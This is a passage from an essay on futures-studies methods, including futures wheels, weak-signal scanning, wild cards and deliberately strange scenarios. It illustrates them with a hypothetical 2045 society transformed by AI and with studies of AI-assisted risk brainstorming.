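The group follows the first of these outwards. If arranging a contract for one afternoon's work costs almost nothing, a business no longer needs permanent departments, because it can hire people, machines and AI separately for each order. Economists have long explained why firms exist partly by the cost of making such arrangements one at a time. In the third ring, most goods and services come from projects that last a week, pay everyone involved and dissolve. Even AI comes from temporary groups of people who own computers. The lasting companies whose taxes were to fund the citizens' income have mostly gone, so the example's assumption about firms no longer holds.

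Challenges to the government could instead weaken parliament. Suppose ministers announce a new tax and 1% of the country's 50 million adults object. The government receives 500,000 well-argued objections, which cost the objectors $25,000 in total. To avoid years in court, ministers start having their AI negotiate with the objectors' AI before they announce anything. By the time parliament votes, the AI systems have settled the terms, and any amendment would reopen half a million disputes. People still elect the parliament, but its votes decide little, so the assumption about voters' power may fail too.

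Neither chain began with a strange idea. But the group could just as easily have followed a chain in which the law schools close, universities sell the buildings and developers turn them into flats, which would have left all five assumptions in place. A wheel gives people several chances to imagine a future that differs from the present, but it doesn't force them to, whereas Dator's transformation future does.

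### The arithmetic of branches and chains

If every item has five consequences, the rings hold 5, 25 and 125 items, or 155 in all. At one minute each, the group needs more than two and a half hours. According to Bengston, a broad change can have 15 to 20 direct consequences or more. With 20 direct consequences and five for each item after that, the rings would hold 20, 100 and 500 items, which would take more than ten hours at the same pace.

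A chain of consequences becomes less likely with each added step. If each step has a 60% chance of following from the one before, a chain of three has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. On average, 27 of the 125 items in the third ring would come about this way, and if the branches are independent, there is about a 99% chance that at least one would. The third ring is therefore a reasonable place to look for surprises, but most of its items would make poor forecasts, even if a vivid chain makes them feel likely.

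The 22% is only the chance that a consequence happens through that one chain. If three independent chains, each with that chance, lead to the same consequence, its probability rises to 1 − 0.784³, or about 52%. A group should therefore combine duplicates before it discards anything. UNDP also treats repetition as a possible sign of a wider problem. But chains that share a first step are not independent, and several people may write the same thing only because they have the same training.

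A group can't discuss 155 items properly, so it has to prune. Dropping the least likely items in each ring tends to remove the chains that lead furthest from the present. A strict version of this is the "rule of unanimity", which Glenn attributes to Peter Wagschal and which allows an item on the wheel only if everyone finds it plausible. The rule is meant to keep out worthless speculation. But if each of five people has an independent 80% chance of accepting an unusual idea, all five will accept it 33% of the time, and a chain of three such ideas will survive only 3.5% of the time.

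Bengston instead accepts even remote possibilities and scores them later. This suits a group that wants more varied scenarios. When the group prunes its list, it can keep an unlikely item that would matter a great deal, or one that contradicts an assumption nobody had questioned.

### What separate branches miss

The two chains from cheap legal work affect each other, which a simple wheel can't show because it gives each consequence only one cause. Once lasting companies disappear, the government needs a new tax to replace the lost revenue, and every new tax attracts 500,000 objections. The government might then be unable to pay the citizens' income, even though it could have coped with either problem alone.

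A futures wheel can also miss feedback. In the wheel that starts with AI doing a day's legal work for five cents, millions of tiny contracts lead to disputes, which need more legal work from AI. If that pushes up the price of computing, a day's legal work may no longer cost five cents. Glenn's example is a new road that attracts drivers, who cause congestion, which leads to demands for more roads. Wheels can reveal such loops, as Glenn points out, but only if somebody notices that an item in an outer ring leads back to the middle. He also describes a version that uses single, double and triple lines instead of rings, so that one item can be a direct result of one thing and an indirect result of another. He warns that without some discipline, a group ends up with "intellectual spaghetti".

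A group cannot check every interaction among 125 items, because they form 7,750 pairs. For the most important consequences, Bengston suggests cross-impact analysis, in which people ask how each one would change the likelihood of the others. Ten items form only 45 pairs, or 90 questions if the group asks about both directions.

People may also react to the prediction itself. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that scenario writers should model AI futures as branching social and technical pathways, instead of adding generic social effects to a technical forecast. It notes that awareness of what AI might do already affects public feeling and may influence the outcome. In the legal example, a finance minister who saw the first chain could stop it from coming true by making every temporary project pay tax before it dissolved.

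### A wheel about ageing forests

*Anticipating cascading change in land use*, by Bengston, Dockry and Shifley, is one of the fullest published examples of a futures wheel. The researchers asked 70 forestry professionals and support staff what would follow from most forests in the northern United States being close in age and growing old. They chose five first-ring consequences in advance, with advice from experts. Small groups then added 65 in the second ring and 319 in the third.

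The groups scored each consequence from −5 to +5 for how desirable it was to public land managers, and from 1 to 9 for likelihood. They could also give +50 to a "triumph" or −50 to a "catastrophe", and anyone who disagreed with the group's score could submit a minority report. Planners can use the scores to identify bad consequences to prevent and good ones that may need help to happen. The groups found 108 consequences that were likely and very bad, but only five that were unlikely and very good. Bengston and colleagues attribute this imbalance to participants' gloomy view of the trend, and suggest inviting people from outside forestry.

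There is some evidence of variety in the third, outer ring. Participants mentioned 42% of its consequences only once, compared with 31% in the second ring, even though a longer list has more room for repeats. One chain led from uncertain timber supplies to worse schools in mill towns. A forest planner might well have missed that connection, but the towns, mills and schools all exist already.

The number of consequences is less impressive than it looks. Bengston and colleagues cite an experiment by James Schreier in which unstructured brainstorming produced mostly direct consequences and almost no third-order ones. But their facilitators encouraged groups to find about five consequences for each item, so the number of third-order consequences largely reflects the instructions. Bengston and colleagues also concede that it is difficult, perhaps impossible, to assess whether the consequences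 are valid.

### Tests on AI products

Although Glenn devised the wheel for teaching, controlled classroom studies are hard to find. For *Advancing futures thinking in the real estate field*, Toivonen collected questionnaires from 114 master's students and property experts who had used the wheel in workshops. Their answers can show whether they found the method useful, but not whether it helped them imagine anything they would otherwise have missed.

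Research on AI products comes closer to a test. For *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) ran ten evaluation workshops with 54 people, mostly in their twenties and thirties and all with degrees. Six workshops considered a chatbot companion, and four considered a system for allocating kidneys to patients. Teams used a futures wheel, free brainstorming or empathy mapping, in which people write down what a particular user would see, hear, say, do, think and feel. Five experts then rated each idea. The table gives their average ratings for the chatbot's risks.

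| Where the risk came from | Plausibility (1–5) | Novelty (1–3) | Severity (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free brainstorming | 3.72 | 1.79 | 3.34 |
| Wheel, first ring | 3.69 | 1.83 | 3.40 |
| Wheel, second ring | 3.55 | 1.71 | 3.44 |
| Wheel, third ring | 3.32 | 1.80 | 3.46 |
| Empathy mapping | 4.03 | 1.90 | 3.61 |

Risks became less plausible towards the edge of the wheel, but not more novel. This is a problem for a method meant mainly to find things people would not otherwise think of. However, each row comes from very few workshops. The teams also followed the rule of unanimity, which may have removed their oddest ideas before the experts saw them.

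The experts' likelihood ratings fell only from 4.51 in the first ring to 4.34 in the third, on a seven-point scale. If the third-ring risks could happen only through a chain of three uncertain steps, the ratings would have fallen much further. Either many of the risks could happen in other ways, or the experts did not consider the whole chain.

What a team reads before drawing a futures wheel affects how far it gets. In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) randomly assigned 11 teams, totaling 40 young chatbot users, to one of two starting lists. Five teams received risks that AI practitioners had thought of. Six received the same number of risks from a network of language models playing people such as a parent, a pharmacist and a policy maker. All the teams then drew a futures wheel about a chatbot companion.

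| Average number of risks per team | Practitioners' list | AI network's list |
|---|---|---|
| First ring | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second ring | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Third ring | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| Whole wheel | 15.6 | 21.1 |

Teams with the AI network's list also named more social, economic and environmental harms, 5.6 on average compared with 2.4. Every team used a wheel, so the experiment shows the effect of the starting list and not of the method. Nobody rated the quality of the teams' ideas. Real wheels can also fall far short of rings of 5, 25 and 125, since the teams with the practitioners' list averaged only one new risk for each risk in the previous ring.

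In this research, a risk could be rated highly novel without involving a society much different from today's. Experts gave top marks for novelty to one of the AI network's own risks, that users might rely on the chatbot too much and neglect real relationships. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research had already documented this harm. It was new compared with a checklist of privacy leaks and software failures.

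AI can also help during brainstorming. In workshops that Govers and colleagues ran, teams assessing a chatbot with an AI assistant's help produced 48% more benefits, risks and mitigations than those without it. Experts rated the AI-assisted teams' ideas as more plausible, but the researchers report no overall gain in uniqueness or novelty. Results for the kidney system were weaker, though AI-assisted teams found more distinctive risks and more effective mitigations. The risks people thought of themselves tended to concern whole systems and longer periods, while those from the AI mostly concerned what the model could or could not do. The assistant ran on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, so newer ones may do better.

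In an earlier experiment, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024, *Farsight*) tested whether people keep the habit after they stop using the tool. Their software shows people designing an AI product a growing tree of possible uses, the people affected and the harms that might follow. They randomly gave each of 42 Google employees the full tool, a simpler version or a standard written guide. Before and after using what they were given, participants spent up to ten minutes listing harms without help.

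On average, people who had used the full tool listed 2.42 more harms than before, and those who had used the simpler version listed 3.00 more. The number barely changed for people with the written guide. More users of the full tool also began to consider harms that result from other harms. For example, after seeing that a filter for offensive language might unfairly reject job applicants, one participant realised that this could undermine the company's efforts to hire a more diverse staff. Raters judged the harms no more likely or severe on average, but they agreed with one another only slightly, so their scores are weak evidence about quality. Participants wrote both lists in the same session, so the habit may not have lasted.

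### From chatbots to advanced AI

The experiments' findings about how people brainstorm probably carry over to larger subjects. Teams thinking about 2045 are also likely to produce fewer branches than the ideal wheel has, and to be influenced by whatever list they read first. The experts' ratings carry over less well. An expert can compare a chatbot's risks with those of products already in use, but has no experience of a country without lasting companies and might call it implausible simply because it is unfamiliar.

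The tasks also discouraged departures from present institutions. Govers and colleagues asked participants to imagine working for the company that made the product, so the company was part of every answer. None of the three experiments measured how many present-day institutions remained in people's ideas. Research on how people use computers commonly has this narrow focus. *Speculating the Impacts of Mediated Social Touch Technology* (2026) cites a review that found most publications in the field present the future as a brief extension of current technology.

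Better evidence may come slowly. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) proposes using experiments to test people's reactions to future technologies, but it recommends studying narrower forms of AI because the most civilisation-changing AI scenarios are hard to turn into a laboratory study.

Bengston advises that wheels work best for narrow, well-defined changes, which suggests dividing advanced AI into parts, with one wheel for cheap legal work, another for cheap medical advice and so on. But each wheel then leaves the rest of the world as it is. In the legal wheel, for example, doctors and builders carry on as before, although AI that could replace lawyers would probably have changed doctors' and builders' work too. Ten full wheels would contain 1,550 items and about 1.2 million pairs of items, far too many to check. A group could instead take one third-ring consequence from each wheel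 and describe a world in which all ten are true, much as the Manoa mash-up combines its seeds.

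## Weak signals and wild cards

Most groups put a change they have already heard about at the center of a futures wheel. Weak signals and wild cards can supply changes that are new to them.

A *weak signal* is early, ambiguous evidence of a possible change. The management theorist Igor Ansoff brought the idea to company planners after the Arab oil embargo of 1973. In *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals*, Ansoff (1975) pointed out that most of the firms the embargo surprised had modern forecasting systems, the lack of which commentators had blamed for earlier corporate crises. *Weak signals from the future* (2025), a guide from the Finnish public fund Sitra, adds that a weak signal has already happened, although it seems strange.

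A *wild card* is an improbable event with large effects. The futurist John Petersen also expects it to happen fast. In *Wild Cards*, he counts very few in the past century and suggests that the last was probably the 1929 crash and the Depression that followed.

Groups usually collect weak signals before they write a scenario, and Sitra suggests asking what would follow if each signal became mainstream. They then add a wild card to the finished scenario to see which parts of it no longer hold.

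### Scanning for emerging issues

In the 1970s the American forecaster Graham Molitor observed that public issues tend to follow an S-shaped curve. At first only one or two people on the margins talk about an issue. It then grows into a trend that specialists can measure, and finally into a problem with its own officials and budget. Molitor's method, *emerging issues analysis*, looks for issues at the bottom of the curve. Dator taught it in Hawaii for about forty years.

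1. The scanner finds out which issues the client already knows about, so as to leave them out.
2. The scanner reads and talks to people at the edges of respectable opinion, looking for ideas that nobody has mentioned before or that keep turning up in unconnected fields.
3. The scanner writes each issue as a flat statement, with the date when it might reach its full effect. The statement should provoke disbelief or even disgust.
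4. Only then does the scanner produce the evidence, which may be thin but must exist.
5. The scanner writes scenarios of how the issue might grow, and the client decides which issues to keep watching.

For the 2045 example, a scanner might write "2041: Machines spend most of the citizens' income." AI agents already shop for their owners, so most people would find this believable, and Dator would call it a trend. "2041: An AI inherits the company that built it" should meet more disbelief, but the scanner would have to find someone who has tried to arrange this.

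Elina Hiltunen devised a quick test for weak signals, which *Weak signals in organizational learning* (2010) reproduces. The user asks whether colleagues laugh at an idea, say it will never happen, are confused by it, have never heard of it, or want to stop discussing it. Five yeses indicate an excellent signal. An absurd idea could also get five yeses, so an idea that passes the test still needs evidence.

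Signals can also mislead. *Weak Signals in Organizational Futures Learning* (Hiltunen, 2010) separates a change from its visible signals and from people's interpretation of those signals. Hiltunen advises going back to primary sources, because a hundred excited articles may all come from one press release. Signals can mislead about timing too. Sitra gives the example of the 1938 "TV monocle", a device like a telephone receiver with a small screen. It never became popular, though people now watch most of their videos on phones.

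Searching for weak signals can reintroduce familiarity bias. Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland (2024) write in *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice* that experts asked for novel issues tend to name important ones that everybody already knows. Software can search far more material, but it usually needs keywords, so someone must already know roughly what to look for. Rowe, Wright and Derbyshire, in *Enhancing horizon scanning by utilizing pre-developed scenarios*, propose using finished scenarios to decide which signals to seek. This makes the search manageable, but the signals found will mostly be early signs of futures the group has already imagined.

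### Robots in the Hawaii courts

Around 1980 the Hawaii judiciary started a futures programme after Dator persuaded its administrator that courts should look further ahead. Inayatullah (1992), in *Linking the Present and the Future in Judicial Bureaucracies*, recalls some of the issues researchers presented to court officials: the rights of robots, the effect of natural brain drugs on sentencing, the secession of Hawaii and a runaway constitutional convention. Inayatullah (2013), in *Learnings From Futures Studies*, adds the possible collapse of the judiciary.

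McNally and Inayatullah argued in *Technology, Culture and Law in the 21st Century* (1988) that there was a strong possibility of robots having "rights" within 25 to 50 years. They reported constant ridicule and said that people in government questioned the credibility of an agency that paid for such research.

Their forecast runs until 2038, so it is still open. I-Connect007's *Robots and AI Could Soon Have Feelings, Hopes and Rights* describes how a European Parliament committee voted 17 to 2 in 2017 to begin drafting rules on AI and robotics, with preliminary guidance on "electronic personhood". The EU's later AI Act created no such status. The Hawaiʻi Supreme Court (2024) set up a committee on AI, partly out of concern about unchecked citations in court filings. Its *Committee on Artificial Intelligence and the Courts Final Report* (2025) covers guidance on using AI, court operations,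 help for people without lawyers, and legal and ethical issues.

The 1988 paper came closest to these concerns in one of its less startling predictions, that judges would use computers to find precedents. It also predicted organic computers in the early 1990s, but they did not arrive. Inayatullah later wrote that the robots issue "accurately maps" the rise of AI. That is true if the issue was that AI would matter to courts, but it is not yet true if the issue was that robots would have rights. Hawaii has not seceded, there has been no runaway constitutional convention, and the judiciary has not collapsed. These failures come from the few issues that Inayatullah chose to name in print, so they are not a fair sample of the whole list.

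Inayatullah defends emerging issues mainly as a way to disrupt people's thinking. Asking whether a robot could have rights, for example, makes a judge consider where anyone's rights come from. Nobody measured whether emerging issues changed the content of people's thinking, and Inayatullah concedes that futurists have no way to measure an increase in "future awareness". After a shift of power within the courts, the researchers had to study trends such as rising caseloads instead, which helped the bureaucracy justify its budgets. The programme ended in the early 1990s, although 32 other states eventually set up commissions on the future of their courts.

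### Hits and false alarms

Judging a list like Hawaii's requires counting both the issues that came to nothing and the important changes it missed. Suppose a scanner in 1985 could have found 1,000 unusual developments, 20 of which would matter greatly by 2025, and listed 100 of the 1,000.

| | Mattered by 2025 | Came to nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Not on the list | 10 | 890 | 900 |
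| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The scanner caught 10 of the 20 important changes, a *hit rate* of 50%. The *false-alarm rate*, the share of unimportant developments that got onto the list, was 90 out of 980, or about 9%. A random list of 100 would include two important changes on average, so the scanner found five times as many as chance would, even though 90% of the items on its list were unimportant.

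Whether so many false alarms are acceptable depends on what they cost. If watching an issue costs $1,000 a year, watching all 100 for 40 years costs $4 million. If early notice of an important change saves $1 million, the scanner's ten hits save $10 million, which is more than the list costs. The random list's two hits would save $2 million, half its cost.

But a random list of 100 still has an 88% chance of including at least one of the 20 important changes. Decades later, someone can write an article about that one success, and readers won't be able to tell whether the scanner had any skill. The story of the robots in Hawaii has the same problem.

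### Lists that researchers have scored

Wintle and colleagues write that hardly anyone has tried to assess whether scans identify the right issues. The main exception is in conservation, where about 25 experts take part in a scan every year. Each expert anonymously submits a few issues that seem new, plausible and potentially important. The group scores them, investigates a shortlist, discusses it at a workshop and scores it again.

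*Ten years on* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019) revisited the 15 issues from the first scan, in 2009. Five, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had had widespread effects. Six had had moderate effects and one had had little, while three had not emerged. Not all of the issues were obvious choices at the time. When researchers questioned 12 conservation organisations in 2010, about three-quarters had not heard of microplastics.

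This is a good record, but Sutherland led both the scan and the review, and "moderate" is a generous category. The experts also look for plausible issues, which probably raises their success rate and excludes anything as odd as robots' rights. Later accounts can make the record look even better. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa*, for example, mentions the five major successes and six moderate ones when it introduces the method, but not the other four issues.

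The review also could not show whether the experts had chosen well, because it covered only the issues they selected. In Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues' *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026* (2026), a panel of 26 cut 96 candidates to 35 and then to 15. Someone could score all 96 in 2036. If 11 of the 15 have had at least moderate effects by then, as in the first scan, and so has about the same share of the 81 rejected issues (59), the panel will have chosen no better than chance.

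In *Looking back from the horizon*, the consultancy Firetail reviews signals from two of its own reports, published in 2014 and 2015. A few became defining trends, the firm had underestimated several, and one or two faded or reversed. Firetail says these are its own qualitative judgments. It also observes that a signal can be right about the direction of change but wrong about its pace or whom it affects, which a simple count of correct signals would not show.

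### A wild card in the 2045 example

People can remember wild cards just as selectively. Petersen's *How "Wild Cards" May Reshape Our Future* (2009) lists "a few" from his 1999 book that no longer looked so wild, including a stock-market crash and terrorism that swamps government defences. Nobody can work out a success rate from a few examples. Stock markets also crash fairly often, so some of the cards may not have been very improbable.

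When a group uses a shock to test a scenario, predicting the shock matters less. The foresight company Envisioning recommends asking where a plan would fail and which of its assumptions the shock would violate. A group can run this test in five steps.

1. List what the finished scenario takes for granted.
2. Choose an event that nothing in the scenario leads to, and give it a date.
3. Follow its effects through the first day, month and year, marking each assumption that fails.
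4. Ask what would have had to exist beforehand for that assumption to hold.
5. Repeat with other events, and look for anything that gives way more than once.

Suppose on 3 March 2045 somebody publishes a cheap way to break the codes that protect electronic payments and signatures. Banks freeze all transfers that afternoon because they cannot tell which orders are forged. At the end of the month, the government owes each of the country's 50 million adults about $1,667 and decides to hand out cash. At five minutes to identify and pay each person, this takes about 104,000 clerks working a 40-hour week. But AI has done nearly all the office work for years, and companies use the same codes to check who is giving it instructions, so anyone can now pose as the owner of a firm's AI and tell it to sell the firm's property.

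Money fails on the first day, and many employers fail within weeks. The state, human voters and human lifespans survive. The wild card also shows that the original five assumptions left one out, that people and machines can prove who they are. The premortem touched on this with the four million citizens invented by criminals, but only as fraud within a working system.

Once the group has added better encryption and spare clerks, it will probably return to its original picture. The shock may also be too familiar. In December 2026, The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* reported that US officials were urging a faster switch to new encryption, though they saw no immediate and widespread danger.

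A group that ignores each wild card because it is unlikely may overlook how likely it is that at least one will happen. An event with a 1% chance of happening each year has an 18% chance of happening within twenty years. For ten independent events like this, the chance of at least one in that period is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

### The Riemann proof and earlier notice

An event may look like a wild card only because people missed a gradual change. Hiltunen (2006) raises this possibility in the title *Was It a Wild Card or Just Our Blindness to Gradual Change?* Dator sees a sudden wild card as a sign of inattentive research.

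The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, had been open since 1859. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026).

Test scores showed that AI was improving at mathematics. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026) reported in July that systems from two Chinese companies had earned full marks on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. But a score cannot rise above 100%, and a contest for school pupils doesn't show how close AI is to solving a famous open problem. The number of open problems that AI had solved was a better guide. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) describes OpenAI's release on 6 October of an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question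 about which problems computers can solve approximately. The release gave people who followed trends more than six weeks' notice that AI could settle problems of this kind.

Scanners might have noticed something earlier by talking to mathematicians. Hiltunen found that futurists value personal contacts more than any other source of weak signals. In *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026), Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs. About 70% said that their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months, and almost all of them answered before 6 October. They may have been reacting to the same test scores, though, and their unease was not a forecast of the Riemann proof.

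Trends in ability are also a poor guide to what AI will discover or how people will respond. *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (The New York Times, 2026) explained how OpenAI's AI in October refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which many results about hard computing problems relied. A forecaster could have inferred from a rising trend that AI would soon settle the question, but not that the hypothesis would turn out to be false. In September, the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers were suing AI companies over an alleged agreement to slow development. A scanner who followed unusual legal arguments had a better chance of anticipating that lawsuit than someone who followed test scores.

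A test of weak-signal scanning would be fairer if it started before anyone knew the results. Searching old forums now for a person who predicted an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis would repeat the mistake of judging Hawaii's list by its robots. In January 2027, researchers could give one group only charts of past progress and ask another to scan fringe sources. Each group would write 50 dated, checkable statements about AI up to 2029. The lists would be the same length because a longer one would score more hits by chance. Judges who did not know which group had written each statement would count the hits and false alarms, and measure how far ahead of the first wide press coverage each hit came. To find what both groups had missed, the judges would also need a list of important developments drawn up by people who had seen neither set of statements.

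## Deliberately strange and implausible scenarios

A horizon scanner who reports a strange idea has to find some sign of it in the world today. People can also invent something strange first and then look for reasons it might happen. This approach fits Dator's rule that any useful idea about the future should appear ridiculous.

### Why a useful idea might sound ridiculous

Dator argues that new technologies let people behave in new ways that clash with values based on older technologies. People first find the new behaviour obscene, impossible or stupid, then get used to it and finally think it normal. In 1967, when Philco-Ford showed its kitchen of 1999, nearly every American state treated sex between men as a crime. Many viewers would have found two husbands in that kitchen absurd or offensive, but by the end of 2015 men could marry each other in every state. Campaigners and judges probably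 had more to do with this than any new technology, so Dator's explanation looks too narrow, though the change in attitudes fits his description.

In *On examining Preposterous! futures* (The Voroscope, 2015), the futurist Joseph Voros puts futures that people judge impossible in a separate class, which he calls perhaps the most important. Kevin Kelly goes further on his blog The Technium. Drawing on the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, he concludes that any believable prediction will be wrong and that nobody will believe a correct one. This is an exaggeration, since home shopping came true after Philco-Ford found it believable enough to put in a promotional film.

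Even if most important changes sound ridiculous beforehand, most ideas that sound ridiculous won't come true. Suppose a group writes down 1,000 ideas about 2045, of which 20 will come true, and that 16 of those 20 sound ridiculous today, as do 882 of the other 980. An idea that sounds ridiculous then has a 1.8% chance of coming true (16 out of 898), while one that sounds sensible has a 3.9% chance (4 out of 102). A forecaster should bet on the sensible ideas, but a group that considered only those would miss 16 of the 20 changes.

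### Weirdtopia

Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and human reasoning, observes in *Building Weirdtopia* (2009) that utopias and dystopias both confirm the moral views their writers started with. A libertarian who describes a free market and then a tyranny of regulators learns nothing from either. He suggests also imagining a third kind of world, a weirdtopia.

1. Choose one area of life, such as government.
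2. Describe a utopia and a dystopia according to your present values.
3. Describe a "weirdtopia", an odd world that matches neither.
4. Check that someone could argue it is better than the utopia. Novelists can skip this step, but Yudkowsky requires it of people who are trying to work out what a good future would be like.

A writer who repeats this for several areas can then try to make the answers fit together.

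Yudkowsky's own example is the public understanding of science. In the utopia, everyone over the age of nine understands Newton and evolution. In the dystopia, people consider science boring and possibly treasonous. In the weirdtopia, people keep science secret to avoid spoiling the surprises. They go through frightening initiations to learn it, and even someone who knows only the basics has done revolutionary work to discover them. The serious argument behind this scenario is that people care more about what they find out for themselves.

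Yudkowsky left five other areas for readers to complete. One reader proposed choosing a president at random every year without telling them. Officials would follow the president around, note anything that sounded like a decree, and put it into effect after the term ended. The proposal is very odd, but it keeps presidents, yearly terms, a constitution and a legislature.

### Two weirdtopias for 2045

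In the 2045 example, a group could reverse the assumption about money in one area and the assumption about human voters in another.

| | Economy | Government |
|---|---|---|
| Utopia | The citizens' income buys everything people want | Well-informed people vote with honest advice from AI |
| Dystopia | The income barely covers the rent | AI companies' propaganda decides every election |
| Weirdtopia | There is no money, and people can order goods only for someone else | People don't vote, and copies of one AI vote for them |

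In the first weirdtopia, automated workshops will make almost anything for free, but you can't order things for yourself. If you want a coat, you have to hope that somebody notices you are cold and orders you one. The argument for this world is that neighbours would still need people whom no employer needs.

The group then has to stop money from coming back. If two people could agree to order each other's goods, they would soon bargain over how many coats a boat is worth. Orders are therefore secret, as ballots are, because nobody pays for something they can't check. Unpopular people might also go without, so everyone receives food and medicine automatically, and a lottery gives each adult ten helpers. If each helper has an independent 30% chance of noticing a need, all ten will miss it 2.8% of the time. The group still needs a rule for scarce things such as houses by the sea. A monthly quota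 of orders would work, but it would be a kind of money that people could spend only on others.

In the second weirdtopia, every adult lives with a copy of the same AI, which votes in that person's place and keeps the vote secret. The copies start with identical values, so they disagree only because they have seen different lives. A nurse's night shifts affect how her copy votes, even if she is too tired to follow politics. Nobody campaigns, because persuading people wins no votes. Each adult has exactly one copy, so a company cannot win an election by running more of them.

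Shared faults are the main danger. Fifty million people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out, but a flaw in the original AI would affect all 50 million votes. The group could let people vote once a year on whether to replace the AI, which would make the system safer but bring back human voters.

Neither world resembles anything the earlier methods produced, but the group still judged both by present values, such as being useful to others and having a fair say. Yudkowsky's fourth step makes this hard to avoid, because a person can argue that a world is better only by appealing to something people already care about.

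### A card game and a short story

In Stuart Candy and Jeff Watson's card game *The Thing from the Future* (2014), players imagine single objects instead of whole worlds. In the original edition, they turn over four cards. The first gives a kind of future, based on Dator's four types, and how far away it is. The others give a setting or topic, a type of object, and the mood it should evoke. Each player describes an object that fits all four cards, and the group votes for its favourite.

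A player with the cards "transformation, a generation from now", "childhood", "letter" and "unease" might write a letter from the electoral office telling a seventeen-year-old girl that her voting AI will arrive on her birthday and watch her for a month before its first election. The letter raises the question of whether she may refuse, which the description of the weirdtopia left out. Random cards can produce combinations nobody would have chosen, but players may vote for the funniest object rather than the most coherent one.

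*Science-fiction prototyping* is the use of short stories to think about a technology still in development. Brian David Johnson, then a futurist at the chip maker Intel, set out five steps for it in a 2011 book. The last assumption in the 2045 example, today's human lifespan, can illustrate the method.

1. **Choose a technology and build a world around it.** By 2045, AI has helped researchers find a treatment that stops ageing.
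2. **Introduce the technology.** The government offers it to everyone at sixty.
3. **Work out how it affects people.** Parents no longer die of old age, so their children do not inherit their homes.
4. **Bring the characters to a point where they have to change.** A woman of 58, still renting, asks her mother to sell the family house and split the money.
5. **Ask what the story has taught you.** Ministers who planned only for the cost of the treatment now know to look at housing as well.

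The story shows a consequence that a budget might leave out, but it depends on a quarrel that present-day readers recognise, so its mothers, daughters and houses are much like today's.

### Alien animals with two eyes

Drawings of imaginary animals provide some of the closest laboratory evidence on whether an instruction can make people rely less on what is familiar. In the 1990s the psychologist Thomas Ward asked people to invent creatures for another planet. *Cultural Variations in Evaluation of Creative Work* recounts that most of the creatures had the symmetry, sense organs and limbs typical of animals on Earth, even when Ward told people to use their wildest imagination. Science-fiction writers showed the same tendency.

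In a later version with 71 students, 99% of the creatures had at least one familiar sense organ, 97% had at least one familiar limb, wing or fin, and 91% were symmetrical. Most students (63%) said they had drawn on particular Earth animals. Judges rated the creatures' originality on a seven-point scale, giving those based on Earth animals an average of 3.18 and the rest 4.34.

Ward and colleagues also had 135 students invent tools for intelligent aliens, and told about half of them that the aliens had no arms or legs. Of those students, 72% still drew on familiar tools, compared with 64% of the others, even though a tool like a hammer is poorly suited to a user without arms. They adapted the design, often by replacing the handle with a mouthpiece. Reversing one assumption in a scenario may similarly leave other familiar assumptions in place. The first weirdtopia, for example, got rid of money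 but kept the ordering of goods.

The wording of an instruction also affects how much people rely on familiar examples. When 203 students invented alien fruit, 66% of those given no special instruction drew on fruit from Earth. The share was not reliably different, at 62%, among those told to be as creative as they could, but it was 48% among those told to let their imagination run free and not to worry about matching real fruit. Average originality was 2.57 with no special instruction and about 3.1 with either of the other two instructions.

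Ward, Patterson and Sifonis (2004) found that people produced more original ideas when instructions led them to think abstractly. Hao (2010), in *The Effects of Domain Knowledge and Instructional Manipulation on Creative Idea Generation*, tried a similar approach with 276 students in Shanghai. Hao told some students to think about what living things have in common, such as organs for taking in food, told others to think of particular animals, and gave the rest no special instruction.

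| Creatures students drew | Common features of living things | No special instruction | Particular animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average originality (1–7) | 4.19 | 3.66 | 3.20 |
| Had unusual senses | 78% | 38% | 31% |
| Had eyes | 58% | 70% | 78% |
| Had legs | 59% | 68% | 67% |
| Were symmetrical | 86% | 86% | 90% |

Instructions to think abstractly raised originality by 0.53 points compared with no special instruction, a moderate effect of a little under half a standard deviation. The students changed the senses far more than the basic body plan, and the differences in legs and symmetry were not statistically reliable.

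Biology students were an exception. When told to think abstractly, they made only 66% of their creatures symmetrical, compared with 96% or 97% for students of other subjects. The three conditions included only 85 biology students in total, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the result suggests that people need to know general principles before an instruction to use them has much effect.

The students also invented sports. Those who thought about the general features of sports scored higher for originality than those who started from particular sports (3.54 compared with 2.82), but here judges found the two sets almost equally playable.

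A group working on the 2045 example could use the same approach by asking how 50 million people might settle disputes, share scarce things and get rid of bad decision-makers, instead of what parliament will be like. It could also invite a historian or an anthropologist, who might play the same role as the biology students. However, applying these results to whole societies is a guess, because the experiments lasted minutes and involved single objects. *The Role of Imagination in Exemplar Generation* also objects that the materials in such studies bring familiar examples to mind. The word "animal" may suggest legs, much as "government" may suggest a parliament. The experiments also don't measure accuracy, since nobody knows what alien animals look like.

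### Does a scenario have to be plausible?

Many scenario writers insist on plausibility because they expect audiences to dismiss anything too strange. *Negotiating Plausibility* (Selin, 2014) describes a nanotechnology project at Arizona State University in which a team wrote ten short descriptions of future products. One was a prison without bars, where a radio signal releases a drug inside any prisoner who crosses a boundary. People tend to call such products impossible, which ends the conversation before anyone has discussed whether the products are desirable.

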